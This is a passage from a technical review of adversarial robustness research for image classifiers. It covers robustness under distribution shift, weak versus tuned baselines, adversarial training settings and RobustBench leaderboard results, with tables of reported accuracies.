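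Fitting the lines requires labelled images from the shifted source, which may not exist. Li and colleagues therefore also measured how often pairs of robust models make the same prediction on attacked images, which requires no labels for the shifted images. Agreement on the original images predicted agreement on CIFAR-10.1 (R² of 0.99) and under impulse noise (0.95). An existing method uses this kind of relation to estimate accuracy on unlabelled data, and these results suggest that the method would also work for robust accuracy.

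### What the lines predict for future models

Li and colleagues extended the lines to a hypothetical model with 100% robust accuracy on the original images. On shifted images, this model would reach 66% on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, 71% on CIFAR-10 under L2 and 43% on ImageNet. They concluded that refining current methods is unlikely to produce high robust accuracy on shifted data.

These figures assume that the trend stays linear far beyond the data, which it may not. The best CIFAR-10 model for L-infinity has about 71% robust accuracy and the best ImageNet model about 60%, so the lines extend 29 and 40 points past the best models. A model with 100% robust accuracy would also have 100% clean accuracy, which no model in the study comes near on ImageNet.

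The low ceilings are also partly due to low accuracy without attacks. For CIFAR-10-R, the robust accuracy line ends at about 20%, but the line for accuracy without attacks gives only about 37% for a model with 93% clean accuracy. No defence could raise such a model's robust accuracy above about 37% without making it better at recognising drawings.

### Methods that depart from the line

To find methods that do better than the trend, Li and colleagues applied effective robustness to attacked images. A model's adversarial effective robustness is its robust accuracy on shifted data minus the value the trend line predicts.

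Most known improvements move a model along the line. Adding synthetic training images to one method raised robust accuracy from 57.2% to 66.2% on the original images and from 35.9% to 42.8% on shifted ones, leaving the model only 0.7 points above the line. AutoAugment, the learned mixture of image transformations, did worse. Compared with simple random cropping, it raised one WideResNet's robust accuracy by 2.7 points on the original images but by only 0.6 on shifted ones.

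Li and colleagues single out several adversarial training methods as promising, but the large gains are for unseen attacks. The three that stand out beat the line for unseen attacks by 16.2, 10.7 and 9.4 points. On shifted images, the same models were 0.7 points below the line, exactly on it and 1.0 point below it. VR, a defence designed for unseen attacks, does rise above the line on shifted images, but at a high price. The table compares it with ordinary adversarial training on a ResNet-18:

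| | Clean | Shifted, no attack | Robust, original | Robust, shifted | Distance from line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% | +0.2 |
| VR | 72.9% | 56.4% | 48.9% | 31.4% | +1.7 |

VR gains 1.2 points on attacked shifted images and loses 8.2 on shifted images that nobody attacks. Few users would accept that exchange.

Methods from research on distribution shift have not helped either. The two corruption defences that Li and colleagues tested had robust accuracy of 0.5% or less on shifted images. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (2022) proposes treating each kind of attack as a separate source of data and training a model to perform consistently across them. In Li and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-18 trained this way scored 26.2% on attacked shifted images, four percentage points below ordinary adversarial training.

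Architecture has a modest effect. Of two ImageNet models by Singh and colleagues, the ConvNeXt has 52.7% robust accuracy on the original images and the vision transformer has 48.3%. On shifted images, the transformer is slightly ahead, with 20.4% against 19.4% for the ConvNeXt.

The largest departures are downward. Rade's network lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. It lost 43 under impulse noise and 38 under shot noise. Models trained with AutoAugment showed a similar but smaller drop. Li and colleagues do not explain these losses, and the networks' robust accuracy on the original images did not predict them.

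### Robustness in unseen domains

OODRobustBench tests models that learned from a single dataset. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, instead trained on several sources of images, called domains, and attacked the models on a domain that they had left out. In PACS, for instance, the domains are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They started from a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and gave it one of two forms of adversarial training, a half-and-half mixture of clean and attacked images or TRADES. The L-infinity limit was 2/255. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over repeated runs:

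| Dataset | Mixture, training domains | Mixture, unseen domain | TRADES, training domains | TRADES, unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 76.0% | 56.7% | 79.9% | 58.0% |
| OfficeHome | 52.3% | 34.0% | 54.5% | 35.8% |
| VLCS | 58.8% | 47.1% | 63.0% | 52.8% |
| TerraIncognita | 52.9% | 4.0% | 58.6% | 5.5% |
| CAMELYON17 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

TRADES was the more robust method in both the training domains and the unseen domain on all five datasets. This supports using results on the original data to infer which method will be more robust on shifted data, although the evidence covers only two training methods. The level of robustness is harder to infer. With the mixture, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita have almost the same robust accuracy in the training domains, but 34.0% and 4.0% respectively in the unseen domain. On TerraIncognita, the training-domain results ranked the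 two methods correctly but did not indicate that both would fail in the unseen domain.

Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unattacked images from the unseen domain. On TerraIncognita, accuracy fell from 44.1% with ordinary training to 27.5% with the mixture. On CAMELYON17, where the task is to find tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data, it fell by only about two percentage points.

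Alhamoud and colleagues also obtained certified results, using randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and derives a guaranteed radius from the votes. On PACS, the average certified radius shrank by only about 6% in the unseen domain. Certified accuracy fell about four times as much in the unseen hospital. Visual similarity did not predict the loss. Photographs were the PACS domain least like the other three by a standard measure of distance between image collections, yet models trained on those three had a larger average certified radius on photographs than on the training domains. Pre-training on ImageNet, which consists largely of photographs, may have helped.

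### What the correlation cannot show about a new defence

On this evidence, if two models come from familiar kinds of adversarial training and differ clearly in robust accuracy, the better one will probably also do better on average across many shifts. A lead of a point or two can disappear or reverse, and a single kind of noise can cause a much larger reversal.

The lines are a weak guide to how a new kind of defence will perform, because they describe only the models they were fitted to. OODRobustBench has the same entry rules as RobustBench, so it leaves out most defences that process the image before classification. A defence that cleans images with a filter trained on clear photographs might work well on clear images but badly on foggy ones, and a line fitted to adversarially trained networks could not show this.

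Correlations between models have broken down in this way before. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that accuracy on ordinary data predicts accuracy under many natural shifts, but not under L-infinity attacks. Ordinarily trained models have almost no robustness to such attacks, whatever their clean accuracy, while several special training methods provide some. Results from ordinarily trained models alone would not have shown that adversarial training could work. A new method could likewise do much better or much worse than Li and colleagues' lines predict.

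Recent theory also suggests that the effect of adversarial perturbations depends on the data. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) analyses training sets in which an irrelevant cue usually matches the label, for example in 95% of cases, and test sets in which it does not. The effect of training on perturbed data on accuracy after the shift depends on how strong that link is and how easily the features separate the classes. The analysis covers only accuracy on unattacked test data, so it does not test the linear relation for robust accuracy.

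Designers of a new defence therefore need to attack it on shifted images, using an attack that suits its mechanism. They can find serious failures without all 79 shifted test sets, since Gaussian noise alone would have revealed the weakness of Rade's network.

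## Why an undefended model is too weak a baseline

A robust accuracy of 30% may be good or poor, depending on what other models reach in the same test. A paper that proposes a defence therefore needs a baseline, and the easiest one to obtain is the same network without the defence. The argument against relying on that comparison has three premises:

1. At the customary perturbation sizes, an undefended model has a robust accuracy close to zero, so almost any change to it looks like a gain.
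2. Adversarial training is public and has survived years of attack, so people who need a robust classifier already have it as an option.
3. A defence that improves an undefended model need not improve an adversarially trained one.

Comparing a new defence with an undefended model measures how much robust accuracy the defence adds to that model. A user wants to know whether the defence alone gives higher robust accuracy than adversarial training, in which case it could replace adversarial training, or whether it raises the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained model, in which case the two could be combined. Neither can be determined from the gain over an undefended model.

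### A starting point near zero

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, tested an ordinarily trained network from RobustBench on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. It was 94.8% accurate on the clean images and 0% accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255. A program that labels every image "cat" would be 10% accurate on CIFAR-10 under any attack, because its answer doesn't depend on the image.

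Something similar happened in the same study, where one retraining method left the network with 9% to 10% accuracy, both on clean images and under AutoAttack. The method had reduced the network to guessing, but the network's robust accuracy was still almost ten points higher than without a defence.

Early results are worth publishing even if they don't beat the strongest defences, because few new ideas can beat a method that has been tuned for years. Adversarial training began with the one-step version of Goodfellow and colleagues, which later proved useless against projected gradient descent (PGD), and a strict referee might have rejected it. But researchers shouldn't describe such early results as progress over existing defences.

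In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked a defence that cleans each image before classification. It raised an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 33.7%, so the idea seems to have some effect without adversarial training. Croce and colleagues still consider this family of defences promising. But 33.7% is about ten points below the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network under AutoAttack, and the defence made each prediction take 176 times as long. A paper on such a defence can report the gain over the undefended network alongside both of these drawbacks.

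An undefended model is often the right control in studies that examine how a mechanism works without proposing a defence. Yin and colleagues put a filter in front of an ordinary network to see whether removing high frequencies changes its errors. Using an adversarially trained network would have mixed the effects of the filter with those of the training. Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar control for checking attacks. Many defences include extra components that only repair side effects of the defence. The evaluator removes the parts meant to provide robustness, keeps the extra components and attacks the remaining model. If the attack still fails, the extra components are probably interfering with it, and the original result is suspect.

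Such studies need a robust baseline only if they also claim that the mechanism makes classifiers more robust than existing methods do. Papers on defences still need an undefended model to show how much clean accuracy is lost. According to *VanillaBench*, they rarely report this loss.

### Adversarial training as the real alternative

Most other defences have a poor record. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and how Athalye and colleagues broke seven of nine defences accepted at one leading conference in 2018. Tramèr and colleagues later attacked thirteen defences. Adversarial training, by contrast, "remains empirically robust". Under AutoAttack, Mądry and colleagues' network scored only three points below its published figure, while several rivals fell tens of points below theirs.

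Many people have tried to lower the robust accuracy reported for adversarial training, whereas usually only the designers of a new defence have tried to lower its figure. The robust accuracy that remains for adversarial training could still be an overestimate.

The same paper lists three weaknesses of adversarial training: it scales poorly with model size, its robustness does not transfer across threat models, and it lowers clean accuracy. A new defence that improves on any of these could be valuable even if its robust accuracy is slightly lower. Its designers would still have to compare it with an adversarially trained model, because an undefended model has no robustness to transfer and loses no clean accuracy.

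A small research group can use an adversarially trained baseline on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet even if it lacks the computing power to train one, because RobustBench offers trained models for download.

For other datasets, some forms of adversarial training need less compute because they use a single attack step. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared 19 fast methods with the multi-step version, using the same network and training schedule for all. The table shows three of its CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18, averaged over three runs. FGSM-RS-CS and LIET are single-step methods.

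| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step, with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 seconds |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 2,605 seconds |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.5% | 48.6% | 1,824 seconds |

Half an hour of training was thus enough to produce a baseline within two points of the multi-step one. Fast methods need some care, because a network trained on single-step attacks can suddenly lose nearly all its robustness during training while its clean accuracy stays high. One of the 19 methods averaged 32.5% accuracy under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 25 points across the three runs, so a single bad run could produce a baseline that is very easy for a new defence to beat.

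The objection that a defended baseline takes too much compute is stronger for large networks on data that nobody has used for adversarial training before. Authors who cannot train such a baseline can also test their idea on CIFAR-10, where the comparison takes little compute.

### Gains that do not add up

The table uses invented numbers to show how a defence can help an undefended model without helping a robust one. All of them are robust accuracies under the same attack.

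| | Undefended network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 0% | 55% |
| Invented defence X | 30% | 55% |
| Invented defence Y | 30% | 50% |
| Invented defence Z | 5% | 58% |

X and Y look equally good on the undefended network, and Z hardly seems worth pursuing, but Z is the only one that helps the adversarially trained network. X might protect only images that adversarial training already protects, and Y might smooth away details that the robust network relies on. Tests on the undefended network would not reveal either problem.

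Croce, Gowal and colleagues examined nine defences that run an optimisation for every input, either to clean the image or to adjust the network. Four of the defences used networks with little or no robustness, with robust accuracy between 0% and 7.7%, and all four raised it, by 3.7 to 33.7 points. The other five used networks that were already robust. One left robust accuracy unchanged at 66.6%, and four lowered it, by 1.0 to 5.5 points.

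These were different defences, so the contrast doesn't prove that any one of them would help an undefended network and harm a robust one. The five on robust networks also show that a strong baseline is not enough without strong attacks. Their original papers reported accuracies about 3 to 13 points higher than those of the underlying networks alone, but these apparent gains disappeared under better attacks.

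*ME-Net* (2019), which proposes a way of processing images before classification, notes that combining this type of defence with adversarial training can work less well than adversarial training alone. But some filters may improve adversarially trained networks. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) compares such networks with and without a filter in front of them. The filter improved robust accuracy by at least 5.5% under every attack tested, and the largest network beat the previous best AutoAttack result without postprocessing by 0.6%. If the filter adds fresh noise at each prediction, AutoAttack may overstate these figures, so an attack designed for the filter would be a better test. An adversarially trained network is still the right baseline, because it shows what the filter adds to adversarial training.

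### Thirty papers on testing neural networks

Ghamizi and colleagues examined how often researchers use weak baselines in neural network testing. Methods in this field search for inputs that a network gets wrong, and sometimes retrain the network on them. The team searched Google Scholar, a preprint archive and GitHub by keyword, and followed the references in the papers they found. This gave 86 papers from 2018 to 2022, and they kept the 30 from top-ranked software engineering venues.

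Of these 30 papers, 22 used only non-robust models, two used models with basic or weak protection, and none used the best robust models of its time. The team judged that the other six appeared before robust models were publicly available. It says the 22 evaluated "robustness improvements" only on non-robust models, but that wording is too strong, because by its own count 21 of the 30 papers did not try to improve the network. At least 13 of the 22 must therefore have only generated or selected test inputs. It is clearer to count only the eight papers for which adversarial training was a relevant comparison, none of which made it.

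The survey covers software engineering, where researchers have less experience with attacks than in machine learning, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is in papers on defences.

The team also tested whether the choice of model changes the conclusions. They took one undefended and five robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench and gave each a further 40 passes of adversarial training. In one version they used the ordinary training images, and in the others they used a testing metric to choose some of the images. One metric was neuron coverage, which counts how many of a network's internal units a set of images activates. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

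| Network | Before | Extra adversarial training | The same, guided by neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.0% | 36.6% | 23.8% |
| Engstrom | 49.3% | 54.2% | 47.2% |
| Carmon | 59.5% | 57.8% | 50.4% |
| Rebuffi | 66.6% | 54.5% | 50.6% |
| Gowal, larger | 66.1% | 64.8% | 63.8% |
| Gowal, smaller | 63.4% | 62.2% | 57.0% |

Using neuron coverage made all five robust networks less robust, which someone who tested only the undefended network would have missed. On that network, it raised robust accuracy by almost 24 points, and by 69 points under PGD, a weaker attack. The other three metrics also raised the undefended network's accuracy, but they lowered the robust networks' accuracy in 13 of 15 tests, and the gains in the other two were 0.1 and 0.5 points.

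Part of the loss comes from the extra training, not the metric. The network by Rebuffi and colleagues fell by 12 points even when retrained without a metric, probably because the new training was worse than the original. The effect of neuron coverage is therefore the difference between the last two columns, which is negative for every network, including the undefended one. Adversarial training produced the whole gain from 0% to 23.8%, and the metric reduced it. Comparing only with the undefended network would have made the metric seem responsible for the gain.

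Conclusions about how well the metrics find errors also changed. The team divided the test images into 40 random groups and checked whether each metric could pick out the groups with the most mistakes. A useful metric should have a strong negative correlation with accuracy. One metric, which measures how much an image's internal representation differs from those of the training images, had a correlation of −0.77 on clean images with the undefended network. With Engstrom's robust network it was +0.83, so the metric would have picked the groups with the fewest mistakes.

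### Early stopping

Adversarial training is a strong baseline only if it is done well. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that researchers had been stopping it too late. In ordinary training, accuracy on test images usually keeps improving or stays level, but in adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks soon after the first reduction in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) and then falls, while the network keeps improving on the training images.

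The table shows how much this lowers robust accuracy. The figures are accuracies under PGD, converted from the error rates in the paper. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | L-infinity, end of training | L-infinity, peak | L2, end of training | L2, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 54.4% | 61.0% | 73.6% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.6% | 56.8% | 68.9% | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.4% | 28.1% | 37.5% | 43.2% |
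| ImageNet | 14.5% | 37.3% | 5.2% | 37.0% |

Training for too long lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity attacks by about eight points, as much as the best new methods had appeared to gain. TRADES had a published accuracy of 56.6%, which many researchers considered a substantial advance, but its training had been stopped early. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, its accuracy fell to 49.4%. When they stopped ordinary adversarial training at its best point, it reached 57.7% with the same network design and attack as in the TRADES paper. Almost all of the apparent progress had come from comparing a method that was stopped early with a baseline that was not.

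Using the test images to choose when to stop training slightly inflates the result. To check for this, the team set aside 1,000 training images and used those to choose instead. A ResNet-18 then reached 53.1%, compared with 53.3% when they used the test images.

They also used the improved baseline to judge other remedies for overfitting. Models trained with cutout and mixup, two popular ways of altering training images, reached 51.2% and 50.9% accuracy at the end of training, less than with early stopping alone. Combining such methods with early stopping added little. The exception was adding unlabelled images, which raised the best accuracy to 59.8%, so a new method could still improve on the strong baseline.

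### Weight decay and other settings

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, noticed that early stopping did not fully explain the improvement, because the baseline of Rice and colleagues was better than that of Mądry and colleagues even without it. They therefore compared the training settings of 21 published methods and found little agreement. The methods trained for 30 to 300 passes over the data, with batches of 32 to 256 images and three different values for weight decay, which determines how strongly training pulls the weights towards zero. Only two of the 21 stopped training early.

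Weight decay mattered most. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 for a large CIFAR-10 network. Weight decay is the only setting that varies within each column.

| Weight decay | Ordinary adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 46.4% | not reported |
| 0.0002 | 48.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.0005 | 52.2% | 53.8% |

With a weight decay of 0.0005 for both, TRADES leads the baseline by 1.6 points. Lowering only the baseline's weight decay to 0.0001 would increase that lead to 7.4 points. With 0.0002 for TRADES and 0.0005 for the baseline, the baseline would win by more than a point. All three weight decays appear in published work, so an author could get any of these results without intending to mislead.

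Clean accuracy does not reveal how weight decay affects robustness. For ordinary adversarial training, it was 85.9% at the lowest weight decay and 86.1% at the other two. The choice of optimiser, the rule for updating the weights, can matter almost as much. On a ResNet-18, replacing the usual optimiser with Adam, a popular alternative, lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 48.5% to 44.0%.

Pang and colleagues point out that poor settings can also hide real improvements. Raising the weight decay alone gave TRADES almost three more points, and their retrained version beat the models then at the top of the AutoAttack ranking. TRADES does seem slightly better than ordinary adversarial training under AutoAttack, although the PGD tests by Rice and colleagues did not show this. Tuning both methods gave a smaller, more accurate estimate of the difference.

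The gains from tuning individual settings also did not simply add together. Softening the training labels raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points and a smoother activation function raised it by 0.5, but using both raised it by only 0.7. Differences this small may be due to chance. The experiments mostly use one dataset, and the team warns that its preferred settings may not suit other datasets.

### Tuned baselines in 2026

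The same problem still affects comparisons of fast adversarial training. In Pan and Yao's tests on CIFAR-10, plain multi-step adversarial training scored 44.3% under AutoAttack. It scored 50.5% with weight averaging, which tests the model using a running average of its weights from many training steps instead of only the last ones. Of the 19 fast methods, 15 beat the plain version, one of them by only 0.01 points, but none beat the averaged version.

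Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass multi-step training. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this is true only when multi-step training is run without weight averaging. The single-step methods used weight averaging, so the fair comparison is with multi-step training that also uses it. On Tiny ImageNet, one single-step method beat that version by 19.9% to 19.8%, a difference within the variation between runs. The real advantage of the single-step methods is that they come close in less than half the time.

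*SORA* (2026), which proposes another fast method, describes a better way to divide tuning effort. The researchers spent at least as much time tuning many of the baselines as tuning their own method. They also used the same settings for their method on every dataset and network, while allowing the baselines' settings to change. If their method still performs better under these conditions, poorly tuned baselines are unlikely to be the reason.

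### Quoting earlier results

Many papers copy the baseline's accuracy from an earlier publication, and that figure is often out of date. Carlini and colleagues say that papers should report every earlier defence's accuracy under the strongest attack anyone has used on it. If a paper claimed 99% and a later attack lowered this to 80%, later papers should report 80%, because the original figure is wrong.

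The rule can make a large difference. Wang and Zhang's model had a published accuracy of 58.6% but kept only 29.4% under AutoAttack. A new defence with a true accuracy of 40% would look almost 19 points worse than the published figure, but it is almost 11 points better than the corrected one. It would still be worse than Mądry's network, at 44.0%. Correcting old results therefore creates many weak baselines, and Carlini and colleagues also tell authors to check that nobody has broken the defences they compare with.

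A related mistake is to compare defences using results from different kinds of attack. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini (2018) imagines a defence A that stops 90% of a fixed set of existing attacks and a defence B that stops only 10% of attacks designed specifically for it. He writes that calling A 80 points better is no fairer than ranking two networks by their accuracy on different datasets. In 2018 he considered this the most common comparison in the literature.

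He explains the problem with a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. Anyone can break it by moving the letters back 13 places. Changing the shift to 14 defeats that attack, but the cipher is no more secure, because the attacker only has to change one number. In the same way, a defence can stop every existing attack by changing a detail they depend on. By 2018 there were more than 200 papers on defences, and well over half of them described defences that worked against such fixed attacks, so another such defence added nothing.

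Comparing two models under the same attacks can still be unfair, because AutoAttack is more likely to overstate the robustness of an unusual new defence than that of an adversarially trained model. If both score 50%, the adversarially trained model is probably more robust. A fair comparison uses the strongest known attack for each model, under the same norm and perturbation limit.

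## Choosing strong baselines and making the comparison fair

The choice of a strong baseline depends on the test, how much data and computing power went into each model, and what the authors want to claim.

### The leading models in 2026

According to the tables that Croce and colleagues publish with the RobustBench library, the leading CIFAR-10 model under L-infinity attacks is a WideResNet-94-16 from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It has 94 layers, most of them 16 times as wide as in the basic design. Under L2 attacks, a WideResNet-70-16 by Wang and colleagues leads. On ImageNet, the leader is a Swin-L, a large vision transformer, trained with a method called MIMIR. On corrupted images, the most accurate models are an ensemble of pruned networks by Diffenderfer and colleagues for CIFAR-10-C and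 a vision transformer by Tian and colleagues for ImageNet-C.

| Test | Leader | Accuracy in the test | Clean accuracy | Undefended network in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | Bartoldson | 73.7% | 93.7% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | Wang | 85.0% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | MIMIR | 59.7% | 78.6% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10-C | Diffenderfer | 92.8% | 96.6% | 73.5% |
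| ImageNet-C | Tian | 67.6% | 81.4% | 39.5% |

The leading L-infinity defence in 2021, by Rebuffi and colleagues, scored 66.56% on CIFAR-10 and now ranks eleventh on RobustBench. The best result in a table copied from a 2023 paper would be 71.07%, which now ranks fourth. The top of the ranking has changed little since 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked Bartoldson's network first in June 2026, and *VanillaBench* found no entry newer than 2024 in July.

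On ImageNet, the top two models are practically tied, at 59.68% for MIMIR and 59.56% for another Swin-L, by Liu, Dong and colleagues. RobustBench uses 5,000 images for this test, so the gap is six images, and either model is a fair baseline. There is no L2 ranking for ImageNet, so authors have to choose some robust networks and test them at a stated perturbation limit. One candidate is the small vision transformer that Croce and Hein retrained for several norms.

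Some papers report higher robust accuracy than the RobustBench leader, but for defences that RobustBench doesn't admit. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports 76.6% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a randomised defence without adversarial training. That figure comes from a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, which averages gradients over 20 runs, so it isn't directly comparable with Bartoldson's 73.7%, which comes from a different test.

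### Gains that disappeared under other attacks

RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has found, not by the AutoAttack result. This matters most for defences that add a component to a network someone else trained. MeanSparse, for example, removes small variations in a network's internal values. Another defence attaches a neural ODE, a block based on differential equations, to Rebuffi's network.

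| Addition | Test | Original network | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on Bartoldson's network | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| MeanSparse on Peng's network | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| MeanSparse on Wang's network | CIFAR-10, L2 | 85.0% | 87.3% | 84.3% |
| MeanSparse on Wang's network | CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.3% |
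| MeanSparse on Liu and Dong's Swin-L | ImageNet, L-infinity | 59.6% | 62.1% | 58.9% |
| Neural ODE on Rebuffi's network | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 66.6% | 71.3% | 64.2% |

Every addition seems to help by 1.0 to 4.7 points under AutoAttack, but with the lowest known figures, each gain becomes a loss. For MeanSparse on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under L-infinity, the lower figures come from Auto-PGD with a smooth approximation of the new component. For the neural ODE, they come from adding images that the attacker had prepared on Rebuffi's original network. These small losses leave no evidence of a gain, but they don't prove that the additions do harm, since the original networks did not all face an equally thorough extra attack.

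*VanillaBench* ranks models by AutoAttack alone, so it lists a MeanSparse model as the most robust in all four of its categories. Anyone choosing a baseline from it should first check the model's lowest known robust accuracy.

### A different baseline for each test

The defences that rank highest under norm attacks are poor baselines for robustness to corruptions. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10-C ranking, Rebuffi's L-infinity network scores 82.8%, while a much smaller ResNet-18 by Kireev and colleagues, trained with AugMix and small perturbations, scores 89.6%. A new defence that scored 85% would beat Rebuffi's network but still be clearly worse than the ResNet-18.

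Under distribution shifts, an undefended network can be a stronger baseline than an adversarially trained one. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an undefended network was 74.4% accurate on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest fog, while three adversarially trained networks were between 22.0% and 38.8% accurate. In their ImageNet-C table, an ordinary ResNet-50 is 39.5% accurate, compared with 36.1% for an L-infinity-trained WideResNet-50-2.

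For natural shifts, the strongest baselines are large networks pre-trained on web images, since the main exceptions to the usual trend in the tests by Taori and colleagues were models with far more training data. The comparison should state what data each of these baselines was trained on. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) lists the training dataset for each of its 36 models, and the datasets range from ImageNet to collections of billions of web images.

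A paper that claims all-round robustness needs several baselines. It should report how far its model falls behind each specialist on that specialist's own test, though one model can't reasonably be expected to beat them all. It should also compare the model with an existing generalist. For CIFAR-10, Rebuffi's L2-trained network is a good choice, with 95.7% clean accuracy, 82.3% under L2 attacks and 88.2% on CIFAR-10-C.

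### Data, size and design

Two models on a ranking usually differ in much more than the defence. RobustBench records each network's architecture and training data, so you can find pairs that differ mainly in one respect. The first four rows of the table give robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the last row gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

| What differs | What the models share | Lower | Higher | Gap in points |
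|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra real images | WideResNet-70-16, from one paper by Gowal and colleagues | 57.1% | 65.9% | 8.7 |
| Network size (ResNet-18 or WideResNet-70-16) | 100 million synthetic images, from a later paper by Gowal and colleagues | 58.5% | 66.1% | 7.6 |
| Details of the design | 50 million synthetic images, similar size (Wang, Peng) | 70.7% | 71.1% | 0.4 |
| Training method and settings | WideResNet-34-10, no extra images | 44.0% | 58.0% | 14.0 |
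| Training norm (L-infinity or L2) | WideResNet-70-16 with extra images, by Rebuffi and colleagues | 82.8% | 88.2% | 5.4 |

The fourth row compares Mądry's network with the best later one of the same design. Several years of better methods and tuning added 14 points, while extra images or a larger network alone added more than half as much. A new defence tested on a large network with extra data could therefore easily beat a smaller baseline without containing any useful idea.

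The training norm made a similar difference on CIFAR-10-C for two other pairs of networks by Gowal and colleagues, with the L2-trained networks scoring 5.8 and 8.5 points higher. When a paper compares its L2-trained defence with an L-infinity-trained baseline on corrupted images, the gap may reflect only the difference in training norm.

RobustBench's extra-data column generally leaves out synthetic images, so it marks the leading network as having no extra data even though that network trained on 300 million of them. *VanillaBench* uses this column and reports extra data for 26.5% of the CIFAR-10 models under L-infinity, but the share rises to about half when the synthetic images mentioned in the notes are included. The best entry with neither kind of extra data scores 58.1%, more than 15 points below the leader, and is the natural baseline for a defence trained only on the 50,000 original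 images.

On ImageNet, too, robust accuracy rises with network size, from 49.5% for the smallest ConvNeXt of Singh and colleagues to 57.7% for the largest. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) attributes recent progress partly to 50 million additional images on CIFAR-10 and to larger networks, such as Swin-L, on ImageNet.

Image resolution can change the task set by a fixed L2 limit. Several of the pre-trained networks in the 2025 study of training data take 384 by 384 pixel images as input, which gives them 442,368 input values instead of the usual 150,528. An L2 limit of 3.0 spread evenly over these values allows a change of about 1.2/255 to each, compared with 2.0/255 at the usual resolution.

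Resizing test images can change how models rank. Until May 2022, RobustBench enlarged ImageNet-C images to 256 by 256 pixels and then cropped them to 224 by 224, although they were already that size. Removing this step swapped the top two models in the ImageNet-C ranking.

### Training compute and the scaling study

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness depends on network size, the number of training images and the quality of synthetic images. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images from several generators. They rated image quality by FID, which measures how far a set of generated images is from real ones, with zero being ideal.

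One of the formulas they fitted can be written as

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+q)^{b}}{D^{\beta}}+E\,(1+q)^{c}$$

L is the loss on attacked test images, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and q is the FID of those images. The other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. A larger network lowers the first term, and more images lower the second. Neither change lowers the third term. Only better images can reduce it, to a minimum of E.

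Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, so doubling both N and D takes four times as much compute. With good synthetic images, the best use of extra compute is to increase both at about the same rate, but with poor images a larger share should go to the network. The formula also predicted the losses well for two image generators that were not used to fit it.

The team tested the advice using the same training compute as Wang and colleagues' L-infinity network, which had 267 million parameters and scored 70.7%. The new network had only 79 million parameters but trained on more images, and it scored 71.6%. Using more compute to train a larger network on more images gave the current record of 73.7%.

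These results make a matched comparison harder to define. Two networks of equal size may have had very different amounts of training, and a large network may do worse than a small one because it saw too few images. For a new defence, it is better to match training compute and report network size separately, because size determines how much compute each prediction takes. If the defence doubles the training compute, the baseline should get twice the compute too, and its designers should be free to use it on more images.

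The formulas also predict a limit of about 90% robust accuracy. Reaching human performance with current methods would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times as many as the record network needed. The exact figures are not very reliable, because they are extrapolated very far from one dataset and one type of network, but they suggest that more compute alone will not solve the problem.

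A small experiment suggests a reason for the limit. Three members of the team and GPT-4 judged the 2,629 attacked test images that the record network got wrong, and could not reliably recognise the original class in 727 of them. Some of these images were unclear, and others looked like a different class. The assumption that changes of up to 8/255 never alter the true label therefore seems wrong for about 7% of the test set.

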